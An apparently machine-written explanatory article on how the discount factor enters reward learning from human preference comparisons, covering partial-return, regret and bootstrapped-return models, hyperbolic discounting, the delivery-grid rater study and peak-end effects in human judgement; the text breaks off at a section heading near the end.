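# Temporal discounting in learning from human preferences: why the rater's discount factor is hard to elicit

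## How time enters a reward learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human preferences is a family of methods for training an AI system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write as a formula. A rater, usually a person but sometimes another model, picks the better of two pieces of the system's behaviour. One algorithm uses many such choices to infer a reward function, which gives a number to each step of behaviour. Another then trains the system to collect as much of that reward as possible.

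Behaviour takes time, so inferring a reward from comparisons requires an assumption about time. If one piece of behaviour has a good moment early and the other has a slightly better moment late, the rater's choice depends on how good the two moments are and how much the delay matters to the rater. Most designers represent the effect of delay with a single number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ (gamma). Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. At γ = 1, timing makes no difference. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away keeps 90 percent of its weight, and a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 percent.

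Nobody can observe a rater's discount factor, γ. It is also hard to explain to raters, and it may not exist, because psychologists and economists have found that people do not usually discount at a constant rate.

### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat. The state is the current room temperature. The action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "heater on below 70°F". Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each with its discount weight:

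G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The discount factor γ is part of the return and therefore part of the goal, so two engineers who use the same reward function but different values of γ can end up with different best policies.

### From a choice between clips to a reward

An engineer can write a thermostat's reward in one line, but it is much less clear how to write one for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used these two robot tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to motivate the method that most later work builds on. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Their software cut the agent's behaviour into segments, which are short stretches of states and actions, and showed contractors pairs of segments as video clips of one to two seconds.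 A contractor could choose either clip, declare a tie, or answer "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data.

Getting from these answers to a reward takes a preference model, a formula for the probability that a rater prefers one segment to another, given a reward function. Christiano and colleagues gave each segment a score by adding up the rewards inside it. Later authors call this sum the partial return. With S₁ and S₂ for the two scores, the model is

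P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(S₁) gives the right-hand form, which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) spells this out. Equal scores give each clip a 50 percent chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73 percent chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. This is called the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper, and is closely related to the model behind Elo ratings in chess. A neural network supplies the reward for each step, and fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also included a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip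 is plainly better.

Some preference models score a segment by its regret instead of its partial return. Regret measures how far the segment's decisions fall short of the best available ones. Other models use the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the rater's estimate of the reward that will follow the segment.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) scores clips without a discount factor γ. According to a footnote to the preference equation, this could be interpreted as assuming a rater who is "indifferent about when things happen" during a clip, and it would have been just as reasonable to include a discount or try to infer the rater's own. The written instructions to contractors are consistent with indifference but don't ask for it. They told contractors to select the clip "in which better things happen". For a task where a robot arm should stay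 near a dot, they ranked being near for a while and far for a while below staying at a middling distance throughout, regardless of whether near or far came first. They didn't specify whether an early success should count for more than a late one.

The undiscounted sum worked well enough in practice. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robot tasks, and a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. These results are fair evidence that γ = 1 does little damage within a two-second clip, but weak evidence about longer clips, where a rater weighs longer delays.

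### The rater's, the inference and the planning discount factor

Christiano and colleagues did discount elsewhere in the same experiments. When they trained policies on the learned reward they used γ = 0.995 for the robots and γ = 0.99 for Atari, in line with settings that had worked well on traditional tasks. So the symbol γ covers three separate quantities:

- The rater's discount factor is whatever weighting of delay lies behind the rater's answers.
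- The inference discount factor is the value that the designer puts into the preference model when fitting the reward.
- The planning discount factor is the value in the return that the policy maximises.

In the 2017 experiments, the rater's discount factor was unknown, the inference factor was 1, and the planning factor was slightly below 1. The gap between the inference and planning factors matters more over longer periods. An Atari clip had 25 steps, and at γ = 0.99 its last step keeps 79 percent of the weight of its first. A reward 100 steps away, about seven seconds of play, keeps 37 percent. Comparisons of such short clips therefore give little information about how raters trade off rewards many seconds apart, but the planning factor sets that tradeoff for the trained policy.

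The discount factors are also separate in imitation, an open-source library for this kind of learning. The preference model has one discount setting, and the simulated rater that replaces a human during tests has another. Both default to 1. The planning factor belongs to the reinforcement learning algorithm, which the library trains on the learned reward.

Other researchers set the discount factors differently. The analysis in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes γ^t in the Bradley-Terry score, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes each trajectory by a discounted sum of its features before fitting a reward to comparisons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses a planning factor of 0.999 to keep returns finite, not to model raters. Without discounting, a policy derived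 from a badly learned reward can avoid the end of the task forever and accumulate a return of minus infinity. A factor just under 1 prevents this and barely changes the returns of good policies. According to Lambert, the usual planning factor for chat models is 1.

The choice of inference factor can change which of two segments scores higher. Suppose segment A gives a reward of 3 now and 0 one step later, while segment B gives 0 now and 3.2 one step later. At γ = 1 the scores are 3 and 3.2, and B wins. At γ = 0.9 B's score falls to 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.88, and A wins. The scores are equal at γ = 3/3.2 = 0.9375. The logistic model predicts only slight preferences, 55 percent for B at γ = 1 and 53 percent for A at γ = 0.9, but a fitting procedure detects them over many comparisons.

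Suppose a rater's own discount factor is 0.9, but the designer has fixed the inference factor at 1. The rater leans towards A. Because the designer has ruled out impatience, fitting the reward to this preference makes the reward in A larger than the reward in B. The mistake can't be detected from the data alone, because a patient rater who really values the later event at 2.88 would answer the same way. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, a study of waiting decisions across biology, economics and machine learning, make the general point that slower growth of a reward and faster discounting look the same to an outside observer.

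Knox and colleagues suspect that learning would go best if all three discount factors were equal. But they point out that a specific rater's γ cannot be observed and that people do not typically discount by a constant factor, so they are sceptical of hard-coding any inference factor below 1. They make an exception for people trained to discount exponentially, as in some financial work. They call their guidance speculative because the question has not been studied rigorously.

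### Why anyone discounts

Another obstacle to equal discount factors is that people and algorithms discount for different reasons, and a reason that justifies one of the three factors may not apply to another. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) lists the main reasons: discounting expresses a preference about time, accounts for not knowing when the task will end, and makes learning algorithms more stable.

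In economics, the discount factor reflects a person's impatience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a structural fact about the person, namely their willingness to give up consumption now for consumption later. In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived a single constant discount factor, strictly between 0 and 1, from two main conditions: the person prefers good things sooner, and only relative delays matter to them, not calendar dates.

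Even a perfectly patient person may discount a later reward, because it might never arrive. If the task has a chance h of ending at each step, a reward t steps away arrives with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. Someone who cares only about expected reward therefore acts as if the discount factor γ were 1 − h, so a 1 percent risk per step gives γ = 0.99. Tannira and Bettencourt consider this hazard the most important origin of discounting, but they note that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those measured in people and animals.

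Under the hazard reading, a γ below 1 can count the same risk twice if the simulator already ends episodes early. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that in tasks that end on success or failure, a discounted objective can favour a policy that succeeds sooner over one that succeeds later with the same probability. Setting γ = 1 removes the bias, and the return stays finite as long as every episode ends.

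Engineers discount rewards to make training steadier, which requires no view about whether sooner rewards are better. Distant rewards are noisy, so giving them less weight makes estimates less noisy. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) starts from an undiscounted problem and introduces the discount factor γ only to reduce variance, which adds some bias.

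Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the evaluation discount factor, which belongs to the task, from the guidance discount factor, which the algorithm uses. They studied temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a state partly from the estimated value of the next one. They proved that lowering the guidance factor in this method is equivalent to keeping the task's factor and adding a penalty on large value estimates, once the reward scale and learning rate are adjusted to match. In small grid worlds with a task factor of 0.99, a lower guidance factor gave clearly better estimates when data were scarce. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) remarks that this practice has blurred what the discount factor is. Textbooks treat it as a property of the task, but engineers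 now set it for convenience.

Only two of these reasons, impatience and a sense of risk, could plausibly affect a rater who is comparing two clips. Noise in value estimates justifies a lower discount factor for planning, but it is not evidence of how the rater discounts. The designer therefore has little reason to assume that there is a single discount factor and copy the planning value into the preference model.

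### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

So far every weight has had the form γᵗ at delay t, which is exponential discounting. The main alternative is hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness. At k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., falling steeply at first and then flattening. Moghimi and colleagues compare the two by the factor that multiplies the weight when the delay grows by one step. This factor is always γ under exponential discounting, but under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 it rises from 1/2 for the step that starts now to 10/11 for the step that starts nine steps from now.

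Hyperbolic discounting makes preferences reverse. Someone with k = 1 per day prefers $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, because tomorrow's offer is worth only 55 cents to them today. The same person prefers $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365 days, because after so long a wait, one more day barely lowers its value. A year later, the second choice has become the first, and they change their mind.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) cites Peter Sozou's 1998 result that hyperbolic weights can come from uncertainty about the hazard rate. Suppose the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−λt), but the hazard rate λ is unknown. If λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving to t is 1/(1 + kt). The intuition is that a task that has lasted a long time is probably safe, so further delay adds less risk. A rater who does not know how dangerous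 a task is might therefore discount hyperbolically without being impatient.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example of reversal within a single plan. A person can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). After buying, they can exercise (−16) or go home (0). After exercising, they enjoy the benefits (+30). Each reward is weighted by 1/(1 + t), where t is always counted from the present moment.

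| Course of action | Worth before buying | Worth once inside the gym |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without buying | 0 | not available |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

At the start, the full plan is the best option. One step later, continuing is worth −1 and going home is worth 0, although nothing about the gym has changed.

An exponential discounter cannot get into this position. At the start, they value the full plan at −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ). If that total is positive, the expression in brackets must also be positive, and that expression is the value of continuing after the purchase. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only form under which the passage of time alone never reverses a preference.

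When preferences can reverse, "the best policy" no longer has a single meaning, so Skalse and Abate define three kinds of planner. A resolute planner maximises value as judged from the start and keeps to the plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naive planner works out the best plan afresh at every step, without foreseeing that it will change its mind, so it buys the membership and then goes home, which is the worst outcome. A sophisticated planner foresees that it would change its mind and waste the fee, so it never buys. Under exponential discounting, all three choose policies that are optimal in the ordinary sense, so most of reinforcement learning does not need the distinction.

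A preference model learned from comparisons must measure delay from some moment, normally the first step of each clip. For an exponential rater the choice of moment hardly matters, because moving it multiplies both clips' scores by the same amount and so preserves their order. For a hyperbolic rater it can reverse the preference. Such a rater prefers a clip of the whole gym plan to a clip of going home, by +1 to 0. If the same footage is cut to begin inside the gym, the rater prefers going home, by 0 to −1. A designer who fits an exponential model to both answers, with going home fixed at 0, can reconcile them only by giving the purchase of the membership a positive reward, as if the rater enjoyed paying for it.

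Planning remains difficult even if the designer recovers both the true rewards and the hyperbolic weights, because the trained policy still has to behave like one of the planners, and the rater's answers don't determine which one. Skalse and Abate leave open which planner describes people best. A resolute assistant would send its user to exercise because the user wanted to before paying, even though the user, now standing in the gym, objects.

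## Choosing a preference model and its treatment of time

A preference model makes assumptions about which events the rater considers and how they discount delay, and the first assumption affects how much the second matters. A rater who judges only the events inside a two-second clip has little to discount, but one who also considers where the agent is heading weighs events that may be minutes away. The second rater's discount factor γ can therefore change their answer even when the clip is very short.

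Researchers commonly discuss three preference models. Each model scores two segments and passes the difference between the scores through the logistic function, so the models differ only in how they calculate the score. In the formulas below, a segment has T steps, numbered 0 to T − 1. It starts in state s₀, ends in state s_T, and earns reward r_t at step t.

### Partial return

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1)

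The rater is supposed to add up the good and bad events in the clip and ignore everything before and after it. The discount factor γ only sets the weight on each step. The first step always has weight 1, so the score of a one-step segment doesn't depend on γ, which matters for single replies from chat models.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this model with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first clip, the car heads for the wall, but the footage stops just before the crash, so the car has not yet lost any reward. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. Partial return is higher for the first clip at every positive value of γ, but most people would presumably pick the second.

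Under partial return, preferences between segments of equal length also don't show whether an extra step is good or bad. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both segments' scores equally, with or without discounting, so the predicted choices stay the same. But the constant can completely change the trained policy. In a task that ends at a goal, an undiscounted reward of −1 per step makes the agent hurry, while +1 per step makes it avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues partly address this by including segments that end early and fixing the reward after the end at 0.

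### Regret

Regret requires two more quantities. V\*(s) is the highest expected discounted return available from state s. Q\*(s, a) is the highest expected discounted return if the agent first takes action a. The difference between them is what the agent gives up by choosing a. Knox and colleagues define the discounted regret of a segment as

regret = sum over t of γᵗ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

and use minus the regret as the score. The bracket is 0 for a best action and positive for any other. The rater is supposed to judge the decisions in the clip, which means being able to recognise good ones.

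The discount factor affects regret in two ways. Outside the bracket, it makes an early mistake count for more than an equally bad later one. Inside V\* and Q\*, it helps determine what counts as a mistake. For example, a long detour to a large prize may be the best plan at γ = 0.99 but a mistake at γ = 0.5. Because of this second role, regret depends on γ even when the clip is a single step.

If every action has a certain outcome, then Q\*(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γV\*(s_(t+1)). Substituting this into the sum makes the value at the end of each step cancel against the value at the start of the next, leaving

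regret = V\*(s₀) − [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1) + γ^T V\*(s_T)].

Regret is the return the agent could have had from the start, minus both the partial return it collected and the return it can still get from where it ended up.

When chance is involved, the two formulas give different results. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision with a good outcome. Under the first formula, the purchase counts against them whatever the draw, while under the second, the win counts in their favor. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* therefore treats the second as a separate model, called change in expected return. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome.

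### Bootstrapped return

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, keep the idea that raters look ahead but drop the requirement that they look ahead correctly. Their score is the partial return plus V(s_T), where V is the rater's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. Their formula has no discount factor. With one, it becomes

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1) + γ^T V(s_T).

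Under this model, the rater adds up the rewards in the clip and then estimates how things will go from its last frame. As in the regret model, γ weights the steps and also affects the estimate of the future, V. But the fitting procedure learns V from the rater's choices along with the reward, so the designer doesn't have to calculate it from an assumed γ, as they would for a regret model.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) write out a discounted version of this kind in *SP3O*, a method that trains a policy on segment comparisons without a separate reward model. In their version, the future term is the return that the policy shown in the clip would go on to earn, plus a bounded error. They argue that a rater may not know the best policy, and so can't estimate regret, but can still extrapolate from the behaviour on screen. They use one γ for the rater and the task, so they assume that the rater's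 discount factor equals the planning discount factor.

Assmus and colleagues show that if the rater's forecast can be wrong by up to ν, and a segment has L steps, the forecast adds an error of at most γ^(L−1)ν to the estimated value of a policy. With 50-step segments, this bound is less than 1 percent of ν at γ = 0.9 but 61 percent at γ = 0.99. Longer segments reduce this error, but for a fixed amount of footage they give fewer comparisons and noisier estimates. In a simulated running task, the best segment length grew with the amount of footage, as their bound predicts.

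### One pair of segments under the three models

Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, and every other step gives a reward of −1. One segment shows the agent taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Neither reaches the goal, so each has a partial return of −1 − γ. A preference model based on partial return therefore predicts that raters will choose each segment half the time, whatever the value of γ.

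For the bootstrapped return, suppose the rater assumes that the agent will head straight for the goal after the clip. The first segment ends one step from the goal, in a state worth 10. The second ends five steps away, in a state worth −(1 + γ + γ² + γ³) + 10γ⁴. At γ = 0.5 this is −1.25, so the end states differ by 11.25. The agent reaches them two steps after the start of the clip, so this difference is discounted by γ² = 0.25, and the scores differ by about 2.8.

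At γ = 0.5, the regret model also gives a total of about 2.8. The steps towards the goal have no regret. The first step away has a regret of 2.25 and the second a regret of 1.125, which the discount halves to 0.56. The two models agree here because both segments start in the same state, the outcomes are certain and the rater's forecast is correct.

| γ | Value one step from the goal | Value five steps from the goal | Difference in score | Rater picks "towards" |
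|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 10 | −1.25 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 0.61 | 10 | −0.8 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4.0 | 98% |

As γ increases from 0 to 1, the difference rises to a peak of about 5.8 near γ = 0.84, then falls. A rater with γ = 0 doesn't care where the clip leads. A fairly impatient rater cares that the goal is near in one clip and far in the other. A perfectly patient rater knows that the agent will reach the goal either way and objects only to the four extra steps, each of which lowers the return by 1.

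So two raters, one with γ = 0.61 and one with γ = 1, give the same answer to this question 98 percent of the time, and even a perfectly measured choice rate wouldn't tell them apart. If the designer also has to learn the size of the rewards, even more values of γ can fit that rate, because doubling every reward doubles the difference. This leaves open whether many different comparisons can recover γ.

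The rater's answer also depends on what they think happens after the clip, especially if they are patient. If they assume that each agent will carry on as it began, they expect the second one to walk away forever, so its end state is worth −1/(1 − γ). This assumption raises the difference in score from 2.8 to 3.0 at γ = 0.5 and from 5.6 to 16.2 at γ = 0.9, and makes it infinite at γ = 1.

The pair also shows that a better γ can't correct for the wrong preference model. If raters nearly always choose the clip that moves towards the goal, a partial-return model with the true rewards can't fit their choices at any γ. To fit them, the model has to assign a higher reward to steps towards the goal than to steps away, as if progress were valuable in itself.

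### The delivery grid study

Knox and colleagues used a delivery game to test which of these models describes people. A van moves on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either event ends the task. Each step gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. The researchers designed the game so that people could easily spot bad behaviour but would struggle to work out the best route from most cells. This makes it a fairly demanding test for a model that assumes raters can tell good decisions from bad ones.

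They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The subjects learned the rules by playing, with rewards presented as dollar amounts, and then played the test map twice. Each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. They also dropped 58 subjects who did badly on a comprehension quiz and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one at least once. That left 50 subjects and 1,812 preferences.

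Because the subjects had learned the reward function, the researchers could calculate each segment's true score and compare the predictions with the answers. They measured cross-entropy loss on held-out answers, where lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. Regret improved on a coin flip by about 1.6 times as much as partial return did.

Both improvements are modest. In terms of probability, partial return gave the subjects' answers a typical probability of about 54 percent, and regret gave them about 56 percent. "Same" answers lower both figures, because no model can score above 50 percent on them. The gap may be larger than for randomly chosen clips, since the researchers chose many of the pairs because the two models disagreed on them.

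A second analysis gives firmer evidence that people look beyond the clip. Knox and colleagues found that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the change in state value from start to end still predicted the answers, with a correlation of at least 0.3. They also fitted a more flexible model with a separate weight for each piece of the regret formula. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the value of the end state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the start state had a weight of −0.53. Pure partial return would give 0 and 0, and regret would give 1 and −1. So the subjects counted the future after a clip almost as heavily as the events in it, but gave the value of the starting position only about half as much weight.

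The researchers then used the answers to learn reward functions and trained policies on them. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often with small training sets, and both models always did with large ones. Much of the partial return model's success depended on the segments that ended early. Without them, its policy did far worse than random driving, while the regret model's policy remained close to perfect. The problem with the constant described above thus occurred with real human answers.

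All of these comparisons set γ = 1 in the preference model, which suits the task because the subjects had learned to maximise a total in dollars and every clip lasted three steps. Because γ was fixed, the study doesn't show how people discount, or whether regret would still perform better if each model had its own best-fitting γ. The end-state weight of 0.94 doesn't measure discounting either, because a rater's discount factor would both lower that weight and change the state values it multiplies.

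### When to hard-code a value below 1

The advice from Knox and colleagues against fixing the inference discount factor below 1 is speculative, and none of their human data tests it.

Knox and colleagues worry that under a wrong γ the fitting procedure will still find a reward function that explains the choices, but there may be no reward function that gives the rater's best policies. They would prefer a model closer to how people discount. Reinforcement learning researchers have approximated hyperbolic discounting with a mixture of exponential value functions, and Knox and colleagues think interpreting preferences over segments is a strong candidate for this technique.

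If people don't discount exponentially, γ = 1 doesn't describe them either, since it is the exponential form with no discounting. The main reason to use it as a default is that it doesn't assume a degree of impatience for which the designer has no evidence. This assumption does little harm with partial return and short clips, but with regret it extends to the end of the task. In the worked pair, moving γ from 1 to 0.9 leaves the partial returns tied but raises the difference in regret from 4.0 to 5.6. A designer who switches to regret because it describes raters better also takes on a larger risk from a wrong γ.

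Deep reinforcement learning adds a practical difficulty, because it often needs a discount factor for planning that is lower than the task's own. Knox and colleagues expect this weakness to be temporary and limited their analysis to simple tasks without it, but they say that using regret in deep learning soon would require more study of how the two interact.

### Raters with wrong beliefs

The regret model assumes that raters know how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy object that people often don't, and that one reason to build AI systems is to help people with decisions they can't make well themselves.

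In their example, a robot in a grid should reach a treasure quickly. Clip A shows one step to the left edge, and clip B shows two steps of ordinary progress towards the treasure. A rater who thinks that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers A. Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around and the learning system has a correct model of it. If the system interprets the choice as a judgement of regret, it has to assign a high reward to the left edge itself, and the robot will go there and stay. A bootstrapped-return fit can instead assign the left edge a high V, because the rater expects good things to follow, and leave its reward low. The system can then discard V and optimize the reward using its own model of the grid.

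Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem gives conditions under which this separation works. It rests on two axioms:

- The rater has preferences among endless futures, including uncertain ones, and some reward function expresses them. One future is at least as good as another exactly when its expected discounted return is at least as high in the limit as γ approaches 1.
- The rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future that starts with the first clip to the future that starts with the second, with both continuing in the way the rater imagines. The imagined continuation may be wrong, but the share of time it spends in each state in the long run must not depend on where it starts.

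If both axioms hold, there is a pair of functions r and V whose bootstrapped return reproduces all of the rater's choices between clips. In any such pair, r also represents the rater's preferences among endless futures, and the rater's mistaken beliefs affect only V.

The proof uses the fact that V cancels when two clips end in the same state, so choices between such clips depend only on r. To measure how good a step is, one can compare a long clip that repeats it with an equally long clip that mixes the best and worst steps. If the rater is indifferent when 70 percent of the mixture is the best step, the repeated step lies 70 percent of the way from worst to best. Such comparisons determine r up to its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects preferences among endless futures.

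Because the first axiom takes a limit as γ approaches 1, it doesn't require a particular γ. Setting γ = 1 would fail, because an endless sum of rewards is usually infinite. Marklund and Van Roy instead subtract the long-run average reward per step, r̄, and define the relative value of a state as the limit, as γ approaches 1, of the expected sum of γᵗ(r_t − r̄). Suppose a robot earns 0 per step until it reaches a goal and 1 per step forever after, so its average is 1. Its relative value is 0 at the goal and −3 three steps away, because it earns 1 less than average on each of those three steps. Both values are finite, and their difference is the reward lost by starting further away. By the second axiom, every imagined future has the same average, so subtracting it doesn't change any comparison between clips.

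The resulting score is an undiscounted sum plus a relative value, so there is no γ to choose. But this assumes a rater of unlimited patience and provides no way to find out how patient the rater is. A rater with γ = 0.9, who prefers a reward of 3 now to 3.2 one step later, violates the first axiom because in the limit the larger reward is always preferred, so the theorem doesn't apply to that rater. The second axiom also excludes imagined futures in which the events of a clip permanently change where the agent spends its time.

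Learning two functions requires a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters who shared a goal on a 5-by-5 grid, but one wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. Their method recovered nearly the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test excluded pairs of clips that ended in the same state. Learning was faster when they used only such pairs, because V then cancels. These pairs also help with discounting. If the two clips have equal length, the term γ^T V(s_T) cancels for any γ, and only the rater's discounting within the clips still matters.

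### Choosing under uncertainty about the rater

A designer rarely knows which score raters use, so it helps to know what happens when the preference model is wrong. Marklund and Van Roy analyzed whether unlimited data would yield a reward function that matches the rater's preferences. They assumed that the learning system has a correct model of how the world works.

| How the rater chooses | Fitted with partial return | Fitted with regret | Fitted with bootstrapped return |
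|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | yes | not guaranteed | yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| By regret, with wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
| By bootstrapped return | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | yes |

Bootstrapped return handles partial-return raters because it includes partial return as the special case where V is 0 everywhere. Regret does poorly in the first row, which fits a simulation by Knox and colleagues in which fitting regret to partial-return choices worked worse than fitting partial return to regret choices. The third row limits Marklund and Van Roy's objection, because switching to bootstrapped return won't help if people judge decisions by regret and have wrong beliefs.

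The evidence on which row describes people is mixed. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the rewards Christiano and colleagues learned from human choices in 2017 seemed to include anticipated reward, which suggests that raters were looking ahead. In the delivery study, the start-state weight was −0.53, about halfway between −1, its value under regret, and 0, its value under bootstrapped return. Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from their human data using a version of bootstrapped return with optimal state values, and regret did as well or better at every training-set size. But that version assumes correct forecasts, so it leaves out the feature that Marklund and Van Roy consider most important.

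Later work has done little to settle this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the undiscounted bootstrapped formula. Assmus and colleagues tested their discounted version in 2026 with simulated preferences. They took the future term from the remainder of each recorded run, so their simulated rater had no false beliefs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* collected new human answers in the delivery game, mainly to see whether raters can learn to follow a given model, but it kept γ = 1 and left bootstrapped return to future work. A direct test would need human raters who share a goal but disagree about the map, like the two simulated raters on the small grid. Testing the treatment of time as well would require clips long enough for an impatient rater and a patient one to give different answers.

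## How raters weigh the moments of a clip, and whether instructions change it

Impatient and patient raters can disagree more about longer clips, but longer clips also make raters rely more on memory. The usual preference models weight the events in a clip by γᵗ, so an early event counts at least as much as an equally good later one. Experiments suggest instead that people judging a past episode rely heavily on its most intense moment and its last one, and that its length has little effect.

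### Peaks, ends and duration

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students hold a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but lasted another 30 seconds, while the water warmed to a slightly less painful 15 °C. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 (69 percent) chose the long one. A student who wanted to minimise pain would have chosen the short trial, since the long one added 30 seconds of pain.

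The choice depended on whether the ending felt better. During the trials, the students rated their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort clearly fell in the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 6 chose the short trial and 5 chose the long one. In a repeat without the ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so rating discomfort during the trial didn't cause the effect.

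These choices fit the peak-end rule from psychology, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense and final moments. Both trials had about the same peak, but the long one had a milder end. The rule leaves out duration, which the students also largely ignored. On average they knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but the correlation between this judgement and their choice was only 0.16.

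A rater watches an agent and doesn't feel its pain, so evidence about observers is more relevant. Kahneman and colleagues describe two studies of observers. In one, physicians and nurses judged patients' overall discomfort during colonoscopies that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Their judgements depended mainly on the worst and last moments, regardless of duration. In the other, people read series of discomfort ratings supposedly given every five minutes by someone going through an unpleasant experience, such as exposure to loud drilling. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the only difference is five more minutes of discomfort. The peak and final ratings explained 94 percent of the variation in these judgements, and duration explained another 3 percent.

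Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, used film clips, which are closer to what a rater watches. Each clip, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier, had a short version and one about three times as long. The pleasant clips received an average rating of 50 out of 100 in the short versions and 53 in the long ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the researchers chose clips without a plot, in which little changed from start to finish. A clip of an agent usually shows progress or failure, which gives the rater more reason to notice how long things take.

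Ignoring duration can change which clip a rater prefers only when the clips differ in length, because the total and the average rank clips of equal length in the same order. In the delivery study, the partial-return model depended on pairs in which one segment ends early. A rater who neglects duration may judge these pairs as if extra steps carried no penalty, and the learned reward will then give the agent too little incentive to finish quickly.

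Endings may also matter less in a clip cut from the middle of a longer run. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment in which pairs of new acquaintances talked for several hours. How people felt in the last conversation closely matched their judgement of the whole relationship if they thought it was over, but not if they expected to talk again another day. A rater who sees the last frame as an arbitrary cut might therefore give it no special weight.

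The peak-end rule has wide support. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled the research and found a large effect, stronger than the effects of an episode's duration or beginning. But the best-known experiments use strong sensations, and *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) points to weaker evidence for milder episodes. When people judged a whole day, the best predictor was the average of their feelings weighted by duration, and they largely ignored how the day ended.

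Even for strong sensations, the end doesn't always help predict what people remember. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, 47 people recalled how breathless they had been during exercise. The peak explained 43 percent of the variation in their answers, and adding the end didn't improve the prediction. For a demanding mental task, *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how much effort people remembered. Rating clips of a robot arm is probably more like judging an ordinary day than like holding a hand in cold water, so raters may not follow the peak-end rule. But the research is a good reason to check whether they give late events more weight than early ones.

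### Discounting and recency

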